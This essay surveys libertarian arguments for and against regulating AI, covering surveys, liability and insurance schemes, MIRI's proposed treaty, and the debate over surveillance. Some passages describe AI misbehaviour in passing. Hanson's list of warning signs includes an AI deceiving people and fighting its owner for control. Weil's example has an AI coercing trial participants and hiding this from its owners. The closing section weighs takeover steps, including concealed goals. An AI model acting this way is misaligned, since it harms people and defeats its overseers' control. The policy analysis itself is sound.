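Importance doesn't give the size of an effect either. The values normally add up to 100%, so in a model with ten scores, one could come first with 13%. If two scores measure similar things, the importance may be split between them, making both look weak. In a sample of 125 people, the order of the top few scores could easily change with different respondents. Berg and colleagues reported that the forest predicted answers significantly better than chance, but a model can do that and still predict poorly. They used scores from psychological questionnaires rather than political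 labels, and many people who value liberty highly don't call themselves libertarian.

At least a fifth of the researchers in the half of the sample that valued liberty most must have supported slowing AI. More than 60% of the whole sample supported a slowdown, so even if everyone in the other half did, the remaining supporters would make up at least a fifth of this half. The true share of this half that supported a slowdown could be anywhere from a fifth to 100%.

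Finding the direction would take little work, since AE Studio's anonymised data and code are public in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*. The usual tool is a partial dependence plot, which shows how a forest's average prediction changes as one score rises. Pedersen and Moss used such plots to check an EA Survey result in which living outside the United States had seemed to affect how people rated AI risk. In the plots, most of the effect seemed to come from a few countries with unusual answers, such as India and the Philippines, and the researchers dropped country from their analysis.

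Even a clear result would describe only people who had already chosen to work on AI safety. Presumably nearly all of them take the danger seriously, so the survey can provide some evidence about which remedies they prefer but very little about whether libertarians are more or less likely to worry about AI.

### Why pro-regulation libertarians seem so pessimistic

In an online discussion among rationalists, one participant remarked that among people who want AI regulated, libertarians tend to be more pessimistic about humanity's chances than non-libertarians. Another pointed out that this pattern would appear even if politics and pessimism were unrelated, so it doesn't show that libertarians worry more.

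The reason is a selection effect called Berkson's bias, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. People are in hospital because something is wrong with them, so a patient who doesn't have one disease is more likely to have another. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can therefore seem related among patients. Similarly, people may favour AI regulation because they are very worried about AI or because they don't mind regulation much. Libertarians mind regulation, so those who favour it anyway are likely to be very worried.

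In an invented sample of 300 libertarians and 900 other people, a third of each group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, a third at 20% and a third at 50%, so both groups are equally worried. Non-libertarians favour regulation if they put the chance at 20% or more, but libertarians favour it only if they put the chance at 50%.

| Invented figures | Libertarians | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
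| Number of people | 300 | 900 |
| Number who favour regulation | 100 | 600 |
| Average estimate, whole group | 25% | 25% |
| Average estimate, those in favour | 50% | 35% |
| Average estimate, those against | 12.5% | 5% |

Libertarians look more pessimistic about AI than non-libertarians among both supporters and opponents of regulation, even though the two groups have identical beliefs overall. This happens among opponents because some libertarians put the risk at 20% and still oppose regulation.

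The same thing can happen when libertarians are less worried. Suppose 180 of the 300 libertarians put the chance at 5%, 90 at 20% and 30 at 50%. Their average is then 14%, below everyone else's 25%. But the 30 who favour regulation still average 50%, compared with 35% for the other supporters of regulation.

Another participant agreed that this could be part of the explanation but thought libertarians were more pessimistic even when people who don't support regulation were included. That may be true, but the evidence was an impression of well-known people in the field, who are also a selected group. People who argue in public can be unrepresentative of their community. Alexander thought his blog's comments seemed full of demands for tougher punishment, but 86% of his survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

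### Politics and AI worry among the American public

In the wider public, politics had little to do with overall concern about AI as of October 2025. The website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The median person's average rating was 2.63. Travis M. reported in *What's scaring people about AI?* that political views had no statistically significant effect on people's average ratings. Age, sex, income, politics and the other characteristics in the model together explained only 8% of the variation.

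The study measured economic and social conservatism separately, which helps here because libertarians are usually conservative on the first and progressive on the second. Neither predicted overall concern. But it did not report results for people with that combination of views, and a sample of 403 would contain few of them.

Conservatives were slightly less concerned about two of the problems, inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16). Both correlations are weak, and even the larger one accounts for only about 5% of the differences in how much people worried about inequality. The three problems that worried people most were misinformation, scams, and authoritarian governments' use of AI. Libertarians have particular reason to fear the last of these.

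An average over 16 problems is a poor measure of worry about existential risk, because someone who worries about scams and job losses can score highly without thinking about extinction. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and found more general worry about AI than in its 2023 surveys, although most people still reported little.

Republicans and Democrats have begun to differ in their opinions of AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by 2026, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction, while Anthropic's was only one point. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, and 32%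 of Republicans and 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers or wages.

The newspaper wrote that Democrats now had almost no favourable view of AI companies, which seems inconsistent with more than a third of them becoming more positive about AI. It linked the change to the Trump administration's support for AI and deregulation. The poll covered companies and jobs, so it doesn't show that Democrats fear extinction more or contradict Clearer Thinking's result about overall concern.

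Trust in regulators also differs by party. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Republicans held the presidency at the time, so the answers may reflect who was in charge more than how much regulation people wanted. Questions like this are a poor guide to the views of libertarians, who may distrust regulators whichever party appoints them.

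## How can people who distrust government want AI regulated?

Some libertarians want the state to leave other industries alone because they expect regulation to slow things down, and they want it to restrict AI for the same reason. One libertarian who made this argument on LessWrong knew several others who shared the view, but doubted that such libertarians were the largest or loudest group calling for AI rules. Most of the people the writer knew in AI policy were liberals or had no clear political label.

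### When delay becomes the benefit

Libertarians commonly complain that regulation makes it more expensive to run a business or do research, so it often slows technical progress and economic growth. Consequentialist libertarians object to this slowdown because progress and growth usually make people better off. But suppose AI development is on course to produce a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that kills everyone. Slowing down would then be the main benefit of regulation, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to build a superintelligence safely.

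One LessWrong user argued that regulation could slow AI development even if officials were incompetent. The user did not expect government tests to catch a dangerous superintelligence, or governments to solve ethics. Agencies would only have to hold the industry back, as libertarians accuse them of doing everywhere else. The user agreed that governments tend to make a mess of things but thought they did so in fairly predictable ways. Another LessWrong user, writing as Norman Borlaug, took this reasoning further in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* and proposed over-regulating AI on purpose.

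Most libertarians believe that regulation generally slows industries, but a particular law could still fail to slow the most dangerous AI work. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes how this might happen in several very short stories. For example, a cautious country could hold back its own companies and let less careful companies abroad take the lead.

It is also uncertain how much researchers would achieve with the extra time. One commenter on the libertarian's post would rather have 10 million researchers working on alignment for 30 years than ten researchers working on it for 3,000. The commenter argued that a year without new computer chips in 2003 would have delayed AI by a year and taught people almost nothing about making it safe. The commenter thought a ban on starting large training runs was the worst kind of delay, because companies would keep improving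 their methods and saving up chips. AI could then advance suddenly when the ban ended, and safety researchers would have no stronger models to study in the meantime. The commenter was more hopeful about safety checks that delay a model's release.

The user assumed that AI will kill everyone by default, but the argument can work with a much lower risk. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, which is about the most any transhumanist could hope for. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so about 0.75% of the people now alive would die during a year of delay. If only people now alive count, that delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

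Someone who puts the risk at 10% could justify a delay of about 13 years on this basis, but only if the delay removed the risk completely. Counting future generations would justify a much longer delay. The argument therefore depends most on how much safer each year of delay makes AI, and there is far less evidence about that than about whether regulation slows industries down.

### What if the result is a dictatorship?

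Drake Thomas, who gave feedback on the post, suggested a case in which a libertarian could expect regulation to make extinction less likely and still oppose it. In his example, without government intervention, superintelligence arrives in 10 years, with a 90% chance that it kills everyone and a 10% chance that a technology executive uses it to create a utopia. With intervention, it takes 20 years, and the chance that the AI does what some person or group wants rises to 20%, but three-quarters of those outcomes are dictatorships.

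| Outcome in Thomas's example | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 90% | 80% |
| Aligned AI, dictatorship | 0% | 15% |
| Aligned AI, good future | 10% | 5% |

Intervention doubles the chance of survival but halves the chance of a good future. With intervention, the chance of a good future is 20% × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance of dictatorship once AI is aligned. This is more than 10% only if *d* is below 50%.

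More generally, if the chance of aligned AI is *a* without intervention and *b* with it, intervention is worthwhile when the chance of dictatorship, *d*, is less than 1 − *a*/*b*. If intervention raised the chance of alignment from 10% to 40%, it would be worthwhile even with a 74% chance of dictatorship. If it raised the chance only to 15%, the chance of dictatorship would have to be below a third.

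The break-even point of one half depends on some assumptions that favour leaving AI alone. In Thomas's example, a private developer who controls a superintelligence never becomes a dictator. If half of the aligned outcomes without intervention were dictatorships too, the chance of a good future would be 5% either way.

The calculation also treats dictatorship as no better than extinction and gives no value to the ten extra years everyone would live. Someone who thought life under the dictatorship was worth at least a third as much as the good future would choose intervention even with Thomas's numbers. But someone who thought the dictatorship was as bad as the good future is good would accept at most a one-in-four chance of it.

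### Is building dangerous AI a form of aggression?

Deontological libertarians can justify AI regulation by appealing to self-defence instead of good results. If a company's training run could kill people who never agreed to the risk, the company is the aggressor, and even a minimal state may stop it.

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that AI companies should have to pay for the risks they impose on others. He compared them to a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust. Many libertarians would make the owner pay for the damage, which would also give him a reason to switch to another metal. In Soares's view, someone who keeps the profits of a gamble while others bear the losses is in effect stealing from them, and AI companies are gambling with everybody's lives.

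Ordinary liability insurance doesn't help, because an insurer would sell cheap cover against the end of the world, knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wanted developers to pay people in advance for accepting the risk. He applied the same principle to airlines, which a strict libertarian might charge a very small amount for the tiny chance that a plane crashes into someone's house.

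The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million. At that price, a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American would cost a developer roughly $13 per person, or $4.4 billion in total, which a large AI company could raise. A 1% chance would cost $130,000 per person, or $44 trillion in total, more than the country produces in a year. The true price of the larger risk would probably be even higher, since people demand more per unit of risk as the risk grows. Soares's scheme would therefore allow very safe projects and stop very dangerous ones without an official having to ban anything.

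In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick struggled with how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. Forbidding every risk would rule out driving. Forbidding only risks with a large expected harm (the probability multiplied by the damage) fits badly with the belief that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though it does almost no damage. Letting people take risks and compensate their victims afterwards isn't enough either, because victims who die can't be compensated, and people who live in fear but escape harm would get nothing.

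Nozick concluded that people may forbid some risky activities but must sometimes compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Someone barred from driving because of epilepsy loses the use of something most people rely on, so the people made safer by the ban should compensate them, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

Nozick did not write about AI, but his examples of Russian roulette and driving help locate the disagreement. Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver has about a 17% chance of killing someone. If building a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it is much closer to Russian roulette than to driving, and its developers have no claim to compensation for a ban. Ordinary businesses that rely on safe AI would have a stronger claim if the ban closed them too. If the chance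 is one in a billion, a ban would be hard to justify at all. So deontologists need an estimate of the risk as much as consequentialists do.

Some libertarians who accept the reasoning about aggression still don't want a democratic government to act on it. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that elections may be no better than markets at judging the danger, because each voter gains almost nothing by studying AI, just as each company gains little by protecting the rest of the world. This is a serious objection to trusting the state's estimate of the danger, but a person who believes the danger is real still needs some way to stop it. Soares turned to governments because he saw nothing else with the power to do so. He supports an international shutdown of AI development as a last resort, after years of technical research that he thinks failed.

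### Yudkowsky's moratorium

Yudkowsky once doubted that a reasonable decree could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers, as he told the science writer John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

In TIME magazine on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. An open letter that day had asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted countries to agree to shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the limit as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement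 built a forbidden data centre, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, MIRI's governance team published a detailed proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would sort training runs by the number of calculations they use:

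- **Below 10²² calculations:** anyone may train a model without permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- **Above 10²⁴:** nobody may train a model.

The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for a very large training run.

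The coalition would also ban some research, which is probably the hardest part for a libertarian to accept. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the upper limit could after four years produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing power at the start. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues also consider morally undesirable. They would rather restrict the work of the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to improve these methods.

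The team wants to act before dangerous models exist, rather than save a pause for later as others propose, because governments would otherwise need to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. It also argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. By the rough calculation above, a 10% risk would justify a halt of about 13 years if only people now alive counted, but the team thinks decades may be needed. Its case for such a long halt is therefore stronger if the risk is much higher or if future generations count. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is more pessimistic and describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome of building a superintelligence with present methods.

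A global agency with inspectors sounds like the opposite of a libertarian policy. In notes to his magazine article, Yudkowsky answered that all law rests on force and that he had only been open about the force his treaty might require. He thought critics who called the treaty "violence" were ignoring the difference between lawful and unlawful force. For example, he opposes restrictive housing laws but doesn't think anyone may shoot a city councillor for enforcing them.

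Yudkowsky developed this answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He wanted a rule that applies to everyone and that people can predict and easily avoid breaking. He wrote that for almost everyone, a ban on building superintelligence would add very little to the list of things they may not do. Hayek defended the rule of law on similar grounds, arguing that people can plan their lives around rules they know in advance, but not when officials decide case by case.

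But much of the proposed system would involve decisions by officials. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would let the head of a new international agency change the limits on computing power and research immediately if delay would be dangerous. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved them. Research that was legal one day could therefore be illegal the next. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised the more basic objection that predictable force and state force are different things. The commenter argued that when Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War, the king was the one breaking the rules.

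Yudkowsky's best evidence that a ban could work without a world dictatorship is the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought that only a global tyranny could stop every country from getting the bomb. But India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever signing the treaty, and North Korea signed it, withdrew and built them too. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a ban on it would have to prevent every such failure, whereas a nuclear treaty can do a great deal of good despite four of them.

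*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers that a country that understood the danger would have no reason to race ahead, since it would die along with everyone else. That is a good answer for governments that share Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the risk. But a government that puts it at 2% and expects to rule the world if it succeeds might well cheat. It could find respectable support for its doubts, such as a Lawfare review that judged the book's central thesis unproven.

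Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt his plan when he proposed it in 2023. He has since said he would count the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

### The narrower proposals of Mowshowitz and Alexander

Other rationalists with libertarian sympathies want far less regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes one of the community's most widely read newsletters on AI, dislikes most regulation and founded Balsa Research, which campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, a law that makes shipping between American ports expensive. On AI, he has supported rules that cover only the largest training runs and require developers to tell the government about those runs, test the models for dangerous abilities and protect the models from theft. He also wants governments to develop the means to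 stop a training run in case they later decide they need to.

This approach keeps the option of a moratorium without imposing one now, and it leaves small companies alone. Its weakness is that somebody has to recognise when to stop. If dangerous abilities appear suddenly, or a model hides them during testing, the government could have the power to halt a training run and never use it. A libertarian might also worry that officials will use that power for other reasons.

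Scott Alexander also supports modest rules, including outside testing, and argues that they would not erase the United States' lead over China. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, by his critic Rohit Krishnan, summarises his argument that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that safety rules would add at most 1% or 2% to the cost of training. If a 2% rise in cost cut American computing power by 2%, the lead would shrink from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more, because American export policy could put the lead anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times. He therefore finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for fear of China while supporting chip sales to China.

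His figures are strong evidence that the rules would cost little, but weaker evidence of how much good the rules would do. One reader of Krishnan's reply pointed out that the leading companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, with the possible exception of Elon Musk's xAI. A law would still stop them from dropping these practices when they became inconvenient, and would cover companies that never adopted them.

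Readers also disagreed about the burden on staff. One thought most researchers would avoid large amounts of compliance work, while another said much of that work was interesting research on what models can do. Alexander has supported a bill along these lines, California's SB 1047, and told its supporters' side of the political fight in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*.

Pessimists object instead that a rule that adds 2% to the cost of training will hardly delay anything. The libertarian who wrote the LessWrong post wanted delay above all and had little faith in tests. People who put the risk near 90% will therefore see Alexander's rules as almost useless, while those who put it near 5% may find them sensible and the moratorium absurd.

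### Making developers pay

Liability fits libertarian ideas about markets best, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its own technology better than any official. But a company can't pay for the worst disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer, so it would have no financial reason to make an even larger disaster less likely.

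In *Foom Liability*, Robin Hanson proposed heavy penalties for companies that come close to causing a "foom", rationalist slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. Hanson is less worried about this than many rationalists, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and do little harm if it wasn't. He reasoned that there would probably be many near misses for every such disaster, and that penalizing them heavily would push companies to avoid the disaster itself.

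Under his plan developers would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay even if they had been careful. The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims and M and F are numbers for lawmakers to choose. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people on purpose
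- its owner monitored it carelessly
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3 and the AI does $1 million of harm. With none of the warning signs, the developer owes $11 million. With three, it owes $297 million, and with all eight, about $72 billion. Hanson would require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay. He later added that most of the extra money should go to a wider group than the victims, which would give people less reason to get harmed on purpose. Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

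Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a similar plan within American law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that victims must currently prove that a developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, and that courts do not count refraining from building the system as one. He would instead apply strict liability, as courts already do to people who use explosives. For disasters too large to insure, he would use punitive damages, which exceed compensation for the victim's harm.

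In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI that runs a drug trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its owners. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have done $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage from that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each another $20 million.

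A $2 billion award covers the risk only if every equally dangerous system causes a harm that people can sue over. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion for companies to expect to pay the full cost. The 0.2% would also be very hard to estimate. A jury that settled on 0.02% or 2% instead would award $200 million or $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

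American law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the compensation. He thinks his scheme is most likely to come through legislation, and that companies need to know the rules before the first accident. He was still arguing for the scheme in a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026).

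Weil would also make developers buy more insurance as their models became more capable. If no insurer would cover a model at a price its developer could afford, and investors wouldn't put up the money either, the developer couldn't release it. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that never has to pay for harm has nothing to insure. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, but would relax the rules for technology that proves safer, as self-driving cars might. A libertarian may like that flexibility, because agencies seldom repeal their own rules.

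Some libertarians distrust the courts too. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, describes himself in *Before Leviathan Wakes* as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. He dislikes the idea of judges second-guessing how companies design software.

The most serious problem for both Hanson's and Weil's proposals is a catastrophe with no near misses before it. Developers who expect no small accidents have little to fear from the courts. Heavy penalties could make things worse if companies learned to prevent small, visible failures without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges both problems, and would link punitive damages to precautions that reduce both small and catastrophic harms. He also accepts that liability does little about races between companies, because no court will blame a developer whose progress frightens another into taking risks.

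Peter McCluskey, a rationalist blogger, discussed Hanson's plan in *Foom Liability*. He first thought it would amount to a near-total ban on human-level AI, but came to see it as a modest improvement on a pause. He suggested that the most ambitious laboratories insure themselves for $10 billion to $100 billion, which he guessed would give them about a tenth of the ideal incentive to be careful. He thought that even with an international agreement, the most likely result (55%) was a ban that some reckless companies evaded but that gave safety researchers one to five more years. He gave only a 10% chance to the outcome he hoped for, in which insurers delayed AI by a year or two and companies did much more safety research.

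## What is the libertarian case against regulating AI?

Libertarians oppose AI regulation for several reasons, only some of which assume that AI is safe. Some expect no disaster. Others accept that one is possible, but think that a state able to prevent it would be worse, or that governments will act too early to do any good. Another argument is that people alive now would die because of delays to AI. Nick Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to spread concern about AI, makes the most careful version of this argument.

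### Counting the technology that never arrives

Max More's proactionary principle grew out of a 2004 Extropy Institute meeting where participants criticised the precautionary principle, a rule found in many environmental treaties. Under a well-known 1999 version of that rule, society should take precautions against a possible harm even if scientists haven't established its cause, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) instead puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict the activity.

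More's main complaint was that the precautionary principle ignores the harm that restrictions do. If people had always followed it, he argued, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. Econlib (2007) traced his reasoning to opportunity cost, which is what people give up when they choose one thing over another. Here, the loss is the progress that a ban prevents, which nobody sees.

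More turned this into a list of rules for making decisions. Under his rules, officials should estimate the benefits they would lose by abandoning a technology, and treat natural and man-made risks alike. They should consider restrictions only if a harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and should allow for people's ability to adapt. They should set a date to review the decision. More preferred compensation to prohibition, and pointed out that the common law already makes people pay for injuries they could have foreseen. In an article for a Terasem journal, he warned that a global regulator could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. He suggested industry standards, public report cards and investor pressure instead.

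Two of More's rules count against early action on AI. He put known threats ahead of hypothetical ones and immediate threats ahead of distant ones, and in 2005 extinction by AI was hypothetical and distant. But he also gave priority to irreversible harm. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could easily justify a restriction under his test, since the harm would be severe, fairly likely and impossible to adapt to.

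The disagreement is therefore mainly about the burden of proof. Max More wants proof of danger before anyone restricts a technology, partly because people learn by trying things. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the first serious failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. More's default suits technologies whose failures people can survive, which includes nearly everything invented so far.

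### What officials don't know, and who tells them

Hayek's argument about central planning applies to regulators too. The people who know most about an AI system work for the company that builds it, and much of what they know is out of date within months. Officials therefore regulate something they can measure, such as the computing power used in training. As training methods improve, a fixed limit will miss dangerous models, but if officials keep lowering it, it will eventually cover harmless ones.

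The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Suppose that complying with an AI law costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend half. Large companies can also lend experts to the government, and those experts will tend to recommend what their employers already do.

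Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made this case in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed a story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted the ban because it made them rich. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if licences shut out start-ups and freely available models. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His firm invests in start-ups, so it would gain from the policy he recommended.

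A LessWrong commenter described a different tactic, in which a company calls for regulation in general but opposes every actual bill. The general support makes the company sound reasonable when it objects to a particular bill. If this is common, companies' public support for regulation is weak evidence about whether they would write the rules.

Bostrom, too, has warned that hasty rules could produce "safety theater", in which paperwork displaces work that would reduce the danger. People who fear extinction from AI can accept most of these objections. A moratorium requires little knowledge of how AI works, and it would hurt the largest developers most, so they are unlikely to be promoting it for profit. Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to licensing than to a moratorium. Exempting small developers, as Zvi Mowshowitz proposes, would protect start-ups, but it wouldn't stop large companies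 from shaping the tests.

### A state strong enough to stop AI

To stop everyone from building advanced AI, an authority would have to watch anyone with enough computers, in every country. Its subjects could not move abroad and no rival power could remove it, so if it became a tyranny, it might last forever. A permanent world dictatorship would itself ruin humanity's future, so people who care about existential risk have as much reason to fear it as anyone else.

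Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has put this argument in religious terms. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he said that stopping AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He expected a world state to have high taxes, and compared it to East Germany with no escape. He also discussed two novels from the early 1900s in which the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world, though neither explains how. Thiel's explanation was that the Antichrist would talk about Armageddon constantly, until frightened people accepted total surveillance in return for "peace and safety".

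Thiel developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. A report carried by SpaceDaily quotes him calling the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and naming Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he also counted Bostrom among the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

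Reason called the lectures "surprisingly libertarian". Thiel described himself as a "humble classical liberal", and he saw tax treaties, sanctions and the surveillance of bank payments as parts of an existing world government. He declined to give a formula for resisting it and told the audience to think for themselves. But he also mocked "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the Cold War CIA for operating as a rogue agency.

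Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objected that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir sells surveillance software and benefits from light oversight. Lichtenberg added that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is good. This is a fair criticism of the lectures, but less so of the essay that prompted it. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his rival, the theologian Hans Küng. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

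Whether Thiel is right about enforcement doesn't depend on his motives. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry about both Armageddon and a world state, but far more about a world state, because almost nobody worries about it. That is a weak reason for ranking the dangers this way, because neglect is a good reason to study a danger but doesn't make it more likely.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

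Bostrom set out the opposing analysis in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large industry, but Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and the threat of punishment would not deter them all.

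The only two general remedies he found were policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He illustrated the policing with a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear while computers looked for suspicious behaviour.

Thiel treats this as a programme, but Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claimed only that if such a technology is coming, that is one strong reason for these powers, and he left open whether the reasons against them are stronger. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accused him of offering surveillance as a cure for everything. After a reader pointed out that Bostrom's claim was more limited, the essay's author agreed that the wording had been sloppy.

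Libertarians still have to answer Bostrom's point about timing. A surveillance system would take years to build, and a black ball might give only days of warning, so a government that waits for clear evidence could be too late. Bostrom acknowledged that building the system early and leaving it switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom, replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see any data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had also found no strong trend and had calculated that a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle kill about as many people per dollar. Hanson also cited the lawyers' saying that extreme cases make bad law, and argued that anyone who imagines unlikely disasters that more government would prevent should also imagine those it would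 cause. One reader answered that thieves don't pay for the weapons they steal, and pointed to the poorly guarded warheads of the former Soviet Union.

AI does not yet resemble Bostrom's home-made bomb, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors could therefore monitor data centres instead of keyboards, as MIRI's proposed moratorium would require. Unless a ban also covers research, as MIRI's would, better methods will reduce the number of chips needed, and Thiel's picture will become more accurate the longer the ban lasts.

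### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover

Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky since 2008 about whether one AI could suddenly improve itself and take over the world. He summarized his side in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) and called a moratorium misguided. For a sudden takeover, an AI would have to find a way of improving itself that was far better than any found before and worked across many subjects, and its owners would have to miss what was happening. The AI would also have to start acting on goals of its own, and those goals would have to become terrible for people. Hanson put the chance of the whole sequence at well under 1%. He noted that sudden large advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long are "each quite rare".

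The calculation depends on how closely the steps are linked. If five steps each have a 30% chance and are independent, the chance of all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But if the first step makes each of the others 80% likely, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or about 12%. A commenter on the quoted passage thought sudden advances and broad ones were closely linked, because an AI that could improve itself would produce both. Yudkowsky would say secrecy and hostile goals are linked too, since a capable system with other goals would have a reason to hide them. Hanson's figure is therefore only as reliable as his view that an AI project would behave like earlier technologies, in which these steps seldom came together.

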